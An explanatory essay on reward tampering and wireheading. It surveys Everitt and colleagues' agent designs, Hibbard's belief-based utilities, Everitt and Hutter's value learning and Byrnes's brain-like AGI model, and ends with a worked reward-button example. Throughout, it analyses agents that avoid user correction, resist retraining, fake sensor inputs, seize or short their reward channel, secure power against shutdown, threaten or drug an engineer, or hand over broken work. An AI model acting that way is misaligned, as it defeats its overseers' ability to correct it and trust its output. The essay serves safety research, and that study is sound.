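Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks. The table shows the reward per step once it has finished pushing them.

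| Plan | Ends up in goal area | Reward received | Score under starting settings | Intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the settings alone | 2 rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Flip the diamond setting | 2 rocks, 1 diamond | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Visit the user | 1 diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A standard agent maximizes the reward it receives, so it flips the diamond setting and collects everything if enough steps remain for the extra reward to exceed the reward lost on the detour.

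A current-reward-function agent that predicts its own later behavior judges outcomes by the starting settings of its reward function. It leaves the diamond setting alone and collects the rocks, because it foresees that flipping the setting would lead it to push in a diamond, a loss under its present reward function. It also walks around the user, because a correction would make it collect diamonds. Everitt and colleagues count this avoidance as reward tampering too. With these numbers, the user ends up worse off than with the standard agent.

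### Whether the agent foresees its own change of goals

The agent avoids the user because of a longer path in the diagram:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The first action affects the settings. The settings affect the agent's next action, which in turn affects the state that its present function will score. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that takes this into account *TI-considering*. TI stands for time inconsistency, the tendency to abandon earlier plans after a change of goals. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that agents would generally try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later versions also pursue it.

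A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later choices. In the example, it expects to collect the rocks whatever happens to the settings. All three plans therefore score 2 per step, apart from any delay, and the agent has no reason to step on the settings tiles or to avoid the user. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the user corrects the agent, which then gathers the diamond as intended. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 to make agents safe to interrupt.

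This agent doesn't seek correction, however. If the user stood in a far corner, it would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. It also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents, and it may waste effort pushing rocks into the goal area and then pushing them out again after a correction. Its objective assumes that its goals will never change, and Everitt and colleagues warn that this may limit how designers can train it.

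Everitt and colleagues suggest that, among common learning algorithms, some variants of SARSA may be TI-considering, while Q-learning may be TI-ignoring. SARSA updates its value estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, which may reflect outside interference. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, even if something makes the agent act differently.

Everitt, Filan and their co-authors had found a similar split in 2016, when they compared three ways for a self-modifying agent to value the future. Suppose the chess program discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that it averages a reward of 0.6 per step while it tries to win, and 0.1 after it stops trying.

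| Agent | Rates the future by | Expects later moves to serve | Keep playing | Send the command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | Its later goal | Either goal | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present goal | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its later goal | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic program sends the command. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that such a change is optimal for any hedonistic agent, because it yields the maximum utility at every step and no plan can do better. They think that, in the worst case, the agent would then act only to survive and keep receiving its deluded utility. The ignorant program has no reason either to send the command or to avoid sending it, so it might do so by accident or damage its own circuits.

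The realistic program refuses to send the command. No matter how a realistic agent modifies itself, its later versions still choose the best actions as judged by the original utility function, at least in situations that actually arise. Hibbard had already proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The later proof also covers agents that settle ties arbitrarily. But it assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, which a real system would have to learn.

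The 2016 paper concludes that self-modification is harmless only if the agent both foresees its effects and judges them by its present utility function. By this standard the TI-ignoring agent is unsafe, because it values the future the same way the ignorant agent does. The 2021 paper nevertheless treats it as a useful design. Both assessments are reasonable, because an agent that doesn't care about changes to its goal accepts both corrections and accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's ability to change the reward function. If the designer isn't sure the specified goal is right, the ability to change it seems more important.

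Realistic agents can also resist the designers in less obvious ways. Exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run, so a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore. And if learning would change its utility function, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

### Learning a goal without influencing the lesson

Designers who want an agent that plans for corrections, or even seeks them, can make it learn its reward function. But the agent might then influence what it learns, for example by making an easier goal look like the right one. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when this problem arises for some types of agents and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Everitt and colleagues take up a condition from later work by Armstrong and others, who call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if its expected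 result is the same whatever the agent does.

*Direct learning* is one design that meets this condition. The agent tries to maximize the intended reward, which depends on what the user wants and by definition can't be changed by the agent. It treats anything the user provides as evidence of what the user wants. Suppose that, in the grid world, it thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Without asking, collecting the two rocks is worth 2 or −2 and collecting the diamond is worth 1 or −1, so both options average 0. If the agent asks first, it can collect whichever the user wants, for an average of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 per step. It therefore visits the user as soon as possible. Stepping on a settings tile would give it no evidence of what the user wants.

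A direct learner must score each imagined future by what it would have learned about the reward function in that future. Its method of learning stays fixed, but its guess at the reward function can change. Programmers could easily get this design wrong by having the agent score every imagined future with its current best guess. Everitt and colleagues point out that this would produce a TI-ignoring agent.

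The learning method includes a rule for how likely the user is to give each kind of feedback, given each possible intention. The agent can't learn this rule from its own data because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to supply it. They might assume that the user is roughly rational, but that assumption doesn't hold for feedback the agent has corrupted. If the rule is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

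Another design uses a *counterfactual* reward function, which is the one the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. In the grid world, the agent predicts that the user would have chosen to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Nothing the agent does in the real world affects what would have happened under the safe policy. The designers don't need to write a rule for interpreting feedback, as long as the agent can learn the process that produces the user's updates and that process would be the same under the safe policy. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

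Both designs can require a lot of computation. They also give the agent a reason to seek more information, possibly by forcefully interrogating the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. The user could then switch off learning if it caused trouble, leaving the agent with its current reward function.

### A sound function with false inputs

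An agent can leave its reward function intact and still feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues separate *reward function tampering*, which changes the function itself, from *input tampering*, which changes the information the function receives. They imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination without going there. The car stops driving, though its reward function is unchanged.

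In a second version of the grid world, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a certain tile to add a fake diamond to its view, up to a total of four. Judging the future by its present reward function doesn't discourage this, since that function already gives a high score to a view full of diamonds. Everitt, Filan and their co-authors acknowledge the same gap in their chess example, where their proof doesn't rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to report victories that never happened.

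If the agent and its reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs to see where it is going. If designers give the reward function a separate camera, the agent no longer has that reason.

A *history-based* reward function depends on everything the agent has done and observed, so it can assign no reward to histories in which the agent taped a picture to the lens. Dewey's utility function also depends on both actions and observations. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker could satisfy its goal with the delusion box because that goal depended only on observations.

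Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable history-based function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. The function rewards the agent for as long as it follows that policy. In the second grid, the agent would have to take one step up and one step right, then stop. This proves little about practical designs, because a designer who knew the right steps could program them directly. A useful function would have to reward good solutions the designer hadn't thought of, without also rewarding new ways of faking them.

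A *belief-based* reward function scores what the agent believes about the world instead of its sensor readings. Hibbard proposed it based on his own motives. While writing, he couldn't see his dogs, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He judged their happiness from his mental model, and he wanted to keep that model accurate. When he watched a film, he used its false observations only to update his model of a make-believe world.

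Hibbard restates the proposal in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The agent first learns a model of its environment, including parts that it can't observe. It then computes the utility of a history h as an average over the hidden histories z that might lie behind it:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) · u(h, z)

*Model-based Utility Functions* gives an example in which a variable in the environment is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and is then set at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. It can observe the variable or use a delusion box to replace the observation. If it observes the variable, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps replacing the observation, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it doesn't use the box.

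The agent has to learn that the variable and the observation are different things. It can learn this during training by turning the box on for a step or two and off again. The observation then returns to its earlier value, so something outside the agent must have stored that value.

Hibbard demonstrates his proposal with two examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. His argument also requires an environment that the agent can't fully predict. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without further observation, so Hibbard's utility function no longer gives it a reason to observe.

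The designers must also write the utility function before the model it refers to exists. Hibbard's example is a function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find John Smith and his health among the concepts it has learned, and may find no match or the wrong one. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on tying values to variables in a world-model, treats this kind of difficulty as the main conceptual barrier to making AI systems pursue what people want.

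Retraining the world-model can cause a further mismatch. Suppose the belief (0.9, 0.1) means that a diamond is probably in the goal area. After retraining, the agent might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), which an unchanged reward function would misinterpret. A TI-considering agent may therefore resist retraining, while a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimization. Under their assumptions, this agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering, provided its reward function interprets its beliefs correctly.

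### Reward as evidence of a true utility function

Utility functions are hard to write, especially for an agent whose internal states its designers can't interpret. Rewards are much easier to provide. Everitt and Hutter therefore proposed *value reinforcement learning*, in which the agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximize that function.

The simplest version doesn't prevent wireheading. When the agent receives a reward r in a state s, it keeps only the candidate functions that assign the value r to s. The agent therefore values s at r and tries to make r as high as possible. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximizer.

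In one example of what can go wrong, a chess-playing agent can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it can also jam its reward sensor at 1. The agent considers two utility functions, both of which rate the neutral position at 0. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the first, which rates losing at −1, and 1/3 to the second, which rates losing at +1. If it loses and jams the sensor, it will receive a reward of 1 for losing, which is consistent only with the second function. It will then be certain that losing is worth 1. The agent therefore prefers to lose and fake the evidence that losing was good.

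To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if two predictions of its reward agree in every state that could result. One prediction comes from the agent's model of what the sensor will report, and the other from its candidate utility functions. With the sensor jammed, the first prediction is a reward of 1 with certainty, but the second gives that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan.

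Everitt and Hutter prove that the restricted agent rates each outcome by its present probabilities for the candidate functions. Losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent now prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. An agent that held up a picture of milk as it opened the door would break the rule. The rule is closely related to Armstrong's earlier suggestion that an agent shouldn't expect its own actions to shift its beliefs about values.

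In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximizer always chose a delusion that gave it the maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule let the restricted agent choose only undeluded states. The simulation is more a check on the mathematics than evidence about realistic systems, because the programmers supplied ten candidate utility functions and identified two undeluded states.

The theory covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the agent's two predictions to agree whenever its sensor is working properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this. The rule still allows a utility function that values the observed reward itself. Such a function fits any reward, even one from a sensor the agent has jammed, so experience can never refute it. Everitt and Hutter hope that the agent would give it too little initial probability to matter.

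### When the incentive to tamper is absent

The results depend on conditions that a designer would have to secure, and each condition can fail:

1. The agent scores every imagined future with its present reward function, or with the result of its present learning process. An agent that maximizes the sum of its incoming rewards fails this condition. A learned value function can also act as a present evaluator, but later rewards may change it.

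2. The agent ignores how its goals will change, or else it has the right reward function from the start. If it foresees changes and its function is wrong, it has a reason to prevent corrections.

3. The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, Everitt and colleagues note, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

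4. The reward function carries no useful information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

5. The reward function scores the state of the world and not its own future settings. A function that gave a high score to having generous settings would favor tampering even if the agent never used any other function.

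6. If the agent learns its goal from people, it can't influence what it expects to learn. This fails if the agent aims at whatever people will want later and can change what they want.

7. The reward function can tell from the agent's history or beliefs whether the task is done. If it misreads some beliefs, the agent may gain by acquiring those beliefs. And if no possible observation would reveal progress on the task, the agent's beliefs won't reveal it either.

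## Agents that plan with a learned value function

Every design in the previous section needs somebody to supply an evaluator, either as a finished utility function or as a method for learning one. People can plan years ahead without being given one, and few of their plans aim to stimulate their own reward circuits. Steven Byrnes argues that a machine that learned and planned as people do would choose by what it had come to value, so it could correctly predict an enormous reward and still have no motive to pursue it.

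Byrnes makes this case in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series he has kept revising into 2026. Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), which nobody has built, would be able to do anything that people and societies can do by thinking. The argument doesn't cover large language models, because he thinks that they get most of their abilities by imitating human text and that nobody can extrapolate from them to brain-like learners.

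### A subsystem that learns and a subsystem that steers

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they *learn from scratch*, meaning their output is useless early in life and improves only through learning. In *Two subsystems*, a post in the series last revised in January 2026, he calls the parts that do the *Learning Subsystem* and estimates that they make up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. They include the cortex, which builds the world-model, and the striatum, which helps to evaluate plans. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *Steering Subsystem*. Genes lay down its circuits in advance. These circuits raise goosebumps when the body is cold, and when food runs short they produce hunger, reduce fertility and start rewarding the cortex for finding something to eat.

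The reward function therefore sits in the Steering Subsystem. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may run roughly similar learning algorithms and still learn very different things, because one brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn and the other rewards high social status. (Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.)

The Steering Subsystem has no access to the ideas people think with. Genes can wire a mouse's brainstem so that the mouse flees from an expanding dark shape overhead, because the brainstem has its own simple visual system. They can't wire in a reaction to the concept of debt, because each person learns that concept separately and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will store it. If debt comes to seem bad, some mechanism has to link the learned concept to a circuit that has no representation of debt.

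Neuroscientists disagree about this division of the brain. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, his notes on the 2026 revision, Byrnes gives what he calls a caricatured list of who holds which view. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly explicitly endorses a cortex that learns from scratch, and Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George would probably agree. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably object strongly, because they think evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules. Other opponents compare the cortex to a network that evolution has already trained, so it can do useful things from birth.

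The model also resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which a new, clever cortex sits on top of an old lizard brain. Byrnes accepts the resemblance but rejects the theory's evolutionary story. The earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all the supposed layers, and in his account both of the model's subsystems are ancient and have grown.

Byrnes traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to innate drives in the Steering Subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem. One of his arguments is that MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, would act at random forever if its reward were always 0. This shows that such a learner needs a source of reward, but not that the Steering Subsystem is the brain's only source. Better evidence comes from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of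 hypothalamic cells that coordinate aggression and others that coordinate parenting. Byrnes expects the same in humans. He also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that facts alone cannot imply what ought to be, though he grants that not everyone accepts it.

The model has admirers outside AI safety. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls it a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialized cost functions into the brain, so this is support from someone who already held a similar view, not an experimental test.

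The argument about wireheading can hold even if some details of the anatomy are wrong. It assumes that an agent evaluates plans with a learned estimate of their value, and that this estimate changes mainly through experience. If Pinker is right that the cortex has built-in modules, people could still plan this way, but they would start life with some of their concepts and perhaps some of their values.

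### How a thought becomes a plan

Byrnes calls the part of the brain that comes up with plans, roughly the cortex, the *Thought Generator*. He uses "thought" for whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, such as seeing, remembering, worrying or intending to stand up. The senses and the world-model restrict which thoughts are possible. For example, a person sitting at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar but can't believe it is happening.

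*Thought Assessors* then evaluate the thought. These are small learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, each of which learns to predict a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem. One might predict a sweet taste and another goosebumps. Another predicts *valence*, Byrnes's word for how good or bad a thought is, all things considered. This assessor is the closest thing in the model to a learned value function. Together the predictions form a scorecard, which describes any thought, however abstract, in terms that the Steering Subsystem's fixed circuits can use.

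Byrnes gives the hypothetical example of a man who ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake, two years ago and has wanted another ever since. As his birthday approaches, he thinks of dropping a hint to his family. His world-model fills in the likely consequences, so the thought now includes the cake as well as the hint. In response to the cake, the assessors predict a sweet taste and a high valence. His Steering Subsystem can't represent a hint or a birthday, but it combines these predictions with its own information, such as whether he is hungry or in pain, to set the thought's actual valence. If the result is good, the thought persists and leads to others, about which relative to approach and when, and eventually he mentions cake at dinner. If the result is bad enough, another thought replaces it.

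Most of the time the Steering Subsystem may adopt the assessor's guess, but it can also override that guess. If the man has a stomach bug, just planning to eat cake becomes unpleasant, even though he still remembers how good it was.

The brain compares plans partly in sequence. Somebody thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and keeps the second thought only if it seems at least as good. Byrnes suggests that the brain can't hold both thoughts at once because they would use the same neurons in different patterns. He cites recordings from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze, in which the animals seem to imagine one route and then the other. The recordings fit this part of the model but don't show that a scorecard passes from one subsystem to another. Byrnes presents the whole model as his current belief, not as a consensus.

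In reinforcement learning terms, the Thought Generator is the actor and the world-model combined, and the valence assessor is the critic. Here, the critic's estimate helps choose the plan as well as train the actor.

The two parts need different training. The Thought Generator learns to produce thoughts with high valence, while the assessors learn to predict accurately. If a single update rule trained both to raise valence, the assessors would quickly learn to rate every thought highly, and the agent would wirehead itself without making any plan. Byrnes thinks that a theory of the brain has to explain why this doesn't happen to everyone soon after birth.

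### Wanting requires a concept

Byrnes argues that people can like or dislike something, such as football, only if they have a concept of it. So on this view, they can't plan to bring about a pattern of sensations they have never conceived of, even if they would find it very rewarding once they experienced it.

This point is partly about the word "like". One reader of the series suggested that someone who enjoys the company of two kinds of cat already likes a third, similar kind before ever hearing of it. Byrnes replied that the person would like the third kind if they thought of it, but for now neither likes nor dislikes it. He compared the suggestion to asking a woman whether she already thought her boyfriend was cute a year before she knew he existed. The distinction matters in practice because a disposition to enjoy something can't guide a plan until the planner can represent that thing.

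The assessors also evaluate a thought about an outcome, not the outcome itself, and a thought leaves out most of the world, so two descriptions of the same future can get different valences. Byrnes imagines a prize-winner who prefers five lovely plates with ten ugly ones to five lovely plates alone, because the mixed set has more plates. The winner prefers five decent plates to the mixed set, because their average quality is higher, and prefers the five lovely plates to the five decent ones. These preferences are circular. Nobody has run this exact experiment, though Byrnes bases it on similar ones. He expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences too, but to notice and remove many of them, as people do, because acting against their own aims interferes with everything else they want.

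If the machine in the engineer's room has no concept of its reward signal, it can't value the 1 itself. It may instead value apps, praise, or the sound of the button. This protects it from wireheading only until it forms that concept, which a general-purpose machine that can read about reinforcement learning will do sooner or later, as people have formed the concept of feeling good.

The planner also does not need to have experienced something to care about it. A machine that values winning a video game will avoid an enemy it has never fought if its world-model predicts that the enemy would make it lose. Similarly, reward could become attractive to a machine that has never valued it for itself. If the machine learned that a high reward total would persuade the engineer to give it more interesting apps to write, and it valued interesting apps, it would have a reason to raise the total.

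### How a concept acquires value

When the man first ate the cake, he tasted its sweetness while thinking about eating this particular cake. The assessors had underestimated the sweetness and the valence, so they adjusted, and the concept of the cake got the credit. Byrnes says that, as a first approximation, whatever thought is active at that moment gets the credit. He reasons that any predictor trained on its errors would do this by default, since the active thought is its input when the error arrives.

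The process is involuntary and can go wrong. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize might come to think more highly of hard work, or of the lucky clothes they were wearing.

Timing complicates the rule. Suppose a man is thinking about last night's television when a stranger punches him in the back. If the assessors updated instantly, he would expect back pain whenever he thought of that programme. Byrnes believes that the brain mostly avoids this by shifting attention to the punch before the update happens, though some spurious association may remain. Nausea, by contrast, produces an aversion to tastes from a few hours earlier, which is roughly how long bad food takes to cause sickness. Experiments suggest a mechanism in which neurons in the brain's taste area stay chemically marked for several hours after they fire, and the brain then credits the nausea to those neurons rather than to the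 current thought.

Built-in biases limit which concepts can get which kind of credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before illness. They don't easily learn to feel sick at a sound or freeze at a taste. Byrnes suggests that the assessor for nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sounds. The learning results are well known, but the wiring is his conjecture. If he is right, a designer could similarly withhold certain concepts from a machine's valence assessor.

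The first concept that predicts a signal well tends to keep the credit for it. Once the assessors can predict the signal, they have no error left to correct, so a second concept that predicts it equally well gets no credit. Byrnes connects this to *blocking*, an effect that behaviorist psychologists found in animals.

A small calculation shows how much the order of learning can matter. Assume that the machine's value estimate V is the sum of the weights on the concepts in its current thought, and that each reward r moves the weight of every active concept by the same fraction of the error:

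V = w_app + w_reward

w ← w + α(r − V)

Suppose the machine writes apps, knowing nothing about its own hardware, until w_app reaches 0.9. It then learns about the reward signal, and thinks of both the app and the signal whenever a reward of 1 arrives. The two concepts share the remaining error of 0.1, so the weights settle at 0.95 for the app and 0.05 for the reward. If the machine had known about the reward signal from the first press, each weight would have settled at 0.5. Byrnes doesn't commit to this formula, and a brain surely does something more complicated, but any rule of this kind divides the error between the concepts.

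The Thought Generator can indirectly influence what the agent comes to like. People can't just decide what they will like, but someone who wants to like something may manage it by thinking the right thoughts at the right time. Similarly, most people can't cry at will, but they can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. A machine might be able to change what it likes more easily, since it could perhaps edit its own assessors.

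### Predicting a reward without wanting it

Byrnes's agent can know that its assessors are wrong about reward. Its world-model may accurately predict that a plan would produce far more reward than the assessors estimate. That prediction doesn't correct the assessors, which still determine what the agent does.

Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, uses himself as an example. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels more or less nothing when he imagines taking it. His explanation is that credit assignment responds strongly to having an intense feeling and hardly at all to reading how cocaine binds to dopamine transporters, so people can get addicted to cocaine by using it but not by reading about it.

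A good reward maximizer might also refuse cocaine if it expected the drug to ruin its later rewards, much as Hutter suggested for AIXI. But it would be weighing a large immediate reward against a larger later loss, whereas Byrnes reports no attraction to the drug that needs outweighing. His report is one person's introspection, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

First-time users are harder to explain, because they take the drug even though they have no experience of it either. The model can account for them, since they may value their friends' approval, novelty, or the idea of feeling good. But then a lack of experience removes only one source of attraction and doesn't guarantee indifference.

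Whether a machine would share Byrnes's indifference also depends on how its programmers train the value function. Dyna, an established type of reinforcement learner, updates its value estimates from both real and simulated experience. If such an agent simulated seizing its reward channel and its model predicted a high reward, the simulation would raise the estimate, and the agent could come to want the reward without ever having had it. An agent can therefore predict a high reward without wanting it if it learns mainly from real experience, as Byrnes thinks brains do. A programmer who wanted faster learning might build an agent that also learns from simulations.

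### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, which is wanting more reward, other things being equal, from a *strong wireheading drive*, which is wanting reward and being willing to sacrifice anything else for it. He very roughly equates the human desire for reward with the desire to feel good. On that reading, almost everyone has a weak drive and almost nobody has a strong one.

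To develop either a weak or a strong drive to wirehead, an agent needs a concept of reward (or of feeling good), and credit assignment must have marked that concept as good. Byrnes concludes that an agent automatically avoids a strong drive once credit assignment has attached value to anything else. An agent that also values apps, for example, has something to lose by wireheading. He thinks a weak drive is much harder to prevent, because the concept of reward is so closely connected with the event that triggers credit assignment.

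The claim about strong drives is true almost by definition, and it is less reassuring than it seems. The machine in the engineer's room gives apps a weight of 0.95 and reward a weight of 0.05, so its drive for reward is weak. A new app that also brings a reward is worth 0.95 + 0.05 = 1 to it, and a reward without an app is worth only 0.05, so it would much rather write the app than hack its memory for a single reward. But if the value of a plan grows in proportion to the reward it contains, a hack that brings more than 20 rewards is worth more than one honestly written app. A hack that lasts for a year would bring far more than 20, so the machine can wirehead even though it cares about apps 19 times as much as about reward.

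Byrnes doesn't establish whether learned value grows in proportion like this. Human wants often level off. Someone who would enjoy one slice of cake doesn't usually find a plan for a million slices a million times as attractive. If the machine's value estimate levels off the same way, a small weight on reward might never outweigh the apps.

The value attached to other things can also fade. Suppose the engineer sometimes leans on the button by accident, so that the machine gets a reward of 1 with no app in mind. The estimate is then 0.05 and the error is 0.95. With α at 0.1, a single accident raises the weight on reward from 0.05 to 0.145. The next time an app earns a reward, the two weights add up to more than 1, so both fall a little. After enough accidents mixed with rewards for apps, the weight on reward approaches 1 and the weight on the app approaches 0, because the app is no longer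 the best predictor, even though it was the first good one. So it isn't enough for an agent to have once valued something else. It has to keep valuing it, and whether it does depends on what it experiences and on details of credit assignment that nobody knows.

To weaken the already weak drive to wirehead, Byrnes suggests using timing and built-in biases so that the reward concept gets little credit. He presumes that removing the drive completely would take special techniques, such as finding the concept inside the world-model and disconnecting it from the assessors, an idea he describes as vague. A reader of the series proposed withholding the reward signal from the world-model's inputs, so that the machine has nothing to form the concept from. The reader called this a hacky patch because it stops working once the machine looks at its own running code.

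Even a weak drive to wirehead is enough to make an agent dangerous because, as Cohen argued about reward maximizers, the agent would expect people to shut it down. Byrnes thinks it might therefore prefer to secure its power supply or build a second AI as a bodyguard before wireheading.

He also mentions that an agent with a weak drive might modify itself into one with a strong drive. But its other values can give it a reason not to. People have preferences about their own future preferences, and a mother who expected that reading nihilist philosophy would make her stop caring about her children would have a reason not to read it. Likewise, a machine that values apps and foresees that wireheading would end its interest in them has a reason to refuse, though that reason is only as strong as its current interest in apps.

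### What carries over from the designed agents

Byrnes considers his agent closer to an observation-utility agent than to AIXI, even though it learns from reward. His earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, describes model-based reinforcement learning in terms of agents with desires. On this view, the current value function serves as a messy utility function, and the reward function acts like an outside editor that occasionally changes it. When the agent does something terrible, credit assignment identifies what motivated the action and makes that less attractive in future.

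Reward has to edit the assessors, because they start out random and would otherwise never learn anything useful. But Byrnes doesn't want them to end up agreeing perfectly with the reward function about every plan, because the agent would then rate a plan to hack the reward as highly as the hacked reward function would, and it would wirehead. A safe agent of this kind therefore needs assessors that reward has shaped a good deal but not completely. A Dewey-style agent doesn't need this, because its designers supply either the utility function U or the rule for learning it.

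Like a current-reward-function agent, a value-guided planner scores possible futures with its present evaluator, so the prospect of higher scores later doesn't by itself give it a reason to tamper. That incentive returns to the extent that the agent has learned to value reward, and valuing the button gives it a different reason to interfere.

The planner may also have some protection against false inputs. If it values the app and not the picture of the app on its screen, it has no reason to fake the picture, because its world-model predicts that doing so would leave it with no app. Hibbard's belief-based agents avoid the delusion box for a similar reason, but their designers would write a utility function that refers to the right part of the model. In Byrnes's agent, the credit goes to whichever concept was active, and "the screen shows a finished app" may have been active just as often as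 "the app is finished".

The proof by Everitt, Filan and their co-authors about realistic agents doesn't apply to the value-guided planner, because it assumes a definite utility function over histories. The planner may prefer one description of an outcome to another description of the same outcome. Its evaluator also changes whenever the planner is surprised, without the planner deciding to modify itself. Like people, it may lose its present goals even though it wants to keep them.

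It does, however, share the realistic agent's motive to resist correction. Byrnes had cited what he calls *real-time steering* as an attractive feature of his model. If separate assessors predicted how well a plan served, say, curiosity and altruism, and a simple formula combined their predictions, engineers could change the formula's weights and redirect the machine's long-term plans immediately, without retraining. A reader objected that a machine with goals would foresee such a change and try to prevent it, for the same reason that it would avoid an unfamiliar enemy in a game. Byrnes agreed that, other things being equal, a machine with preferences about the future would definitely want to take control of the weights itself.

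## What each kind of agent does with a reward button

Suppose the engineer's machine has 100 steps left to run and understands the whole arrangement, including the wire behind the wall. It can keep writing apps, for which the engineer will press the button 60 times. It can seize the button and press it. Or it can open the wall and short the wire, which delivers a 1 at each step without a button press. This invented case uses numbers that make the agents in the dispute choose differently.

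| Plan | Chance of success | Result of success | Expected reward | Expected presses | Finished apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write apps | 1 | 60 presses | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Seize the button | 0.8 | 95 presses | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| Short the wire | 0.9 | 99 units of reward, no press | 89.1 | 0 | 0 |

Seizing the button takes five steps and shorting the wire takes one, so neither plan yields reward for all 100 steps. If an attempt fails, the engineer switches the machine off and it gets no reward.

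A reward maximizer compares the plans by expected reward. It shorts the wire, because 89.1 is more than 76 or 60.

A value-guided planner that values only visible presses seizes the button because it expects 76 presses from doing so, compared with 60 from writing apps and none from the shorted wire. It can predict the reward from the wire as accurately as the reward maximizer can, but its value function gives that prediction no weight.

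An agent that scores the future with its current reward function keeps working if that function counts finished apps in the world, since the other two plans produce no apps. If the function counted button presses, this agent would seize the button too, because keeping the current function doesn't prevent input tampering.

Suppose the engineer bolts the button down, which lowers the chance of seizing it to 0.6. The planner expects only 57 presses from an attempt, so it goes back to writing apps for 60 presses. The two plans tie when the chance is 60/95, or about 0.63. The bolts don't affect the reward maximizer, which still shorts the wire.

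The planner still has no interest in apps. If it could hand over a broken app at each of 100 steps and the engineer pressed the button for 70% of them, it would expect 70 presses and stop writing working apps. The case also assumes that the planner values a press no matter who makes it. A planner that valued only the engineer's presses would gain nothing by taking the button, and would look for ways to threaten or drug the engineer into pressing it.

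### How a machine comes to want the press

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes argues that designers could deliberately make a brain-like machine want its reward button pressed. He compares the method to getting a person or an animal hooked on a drug.

The machine should already understand the world fairly well, perhaps from watching videos in a sealed training environment. The engineer then presses the button a few times while the machine watches, for example over a video feed. Because the machine sees a press just before each reward, credit assignment can easily link the two. Describing the button to the machine isn't enough, just as describing cocaine to someone isn't enough to make them addicted. Other sources of reward, such as a built-in curiosity drive, must be much weaker than the button. To be safe, the engineer could turn them off and reset the value function to zero beforehand.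 The engineer also needs a track record of pressing the button when promised, since the machine will work for a press only if it expects to get one.

Byrnes usually considers it hard to give a machine a chosen goal, but he calls making it want button presses "easy mode". A press is concrete and reliably precedes the reward, while a goal such as being helpful is abstract. He also assumes that security is good enough to keep the machine from getting presses in unintended ways.

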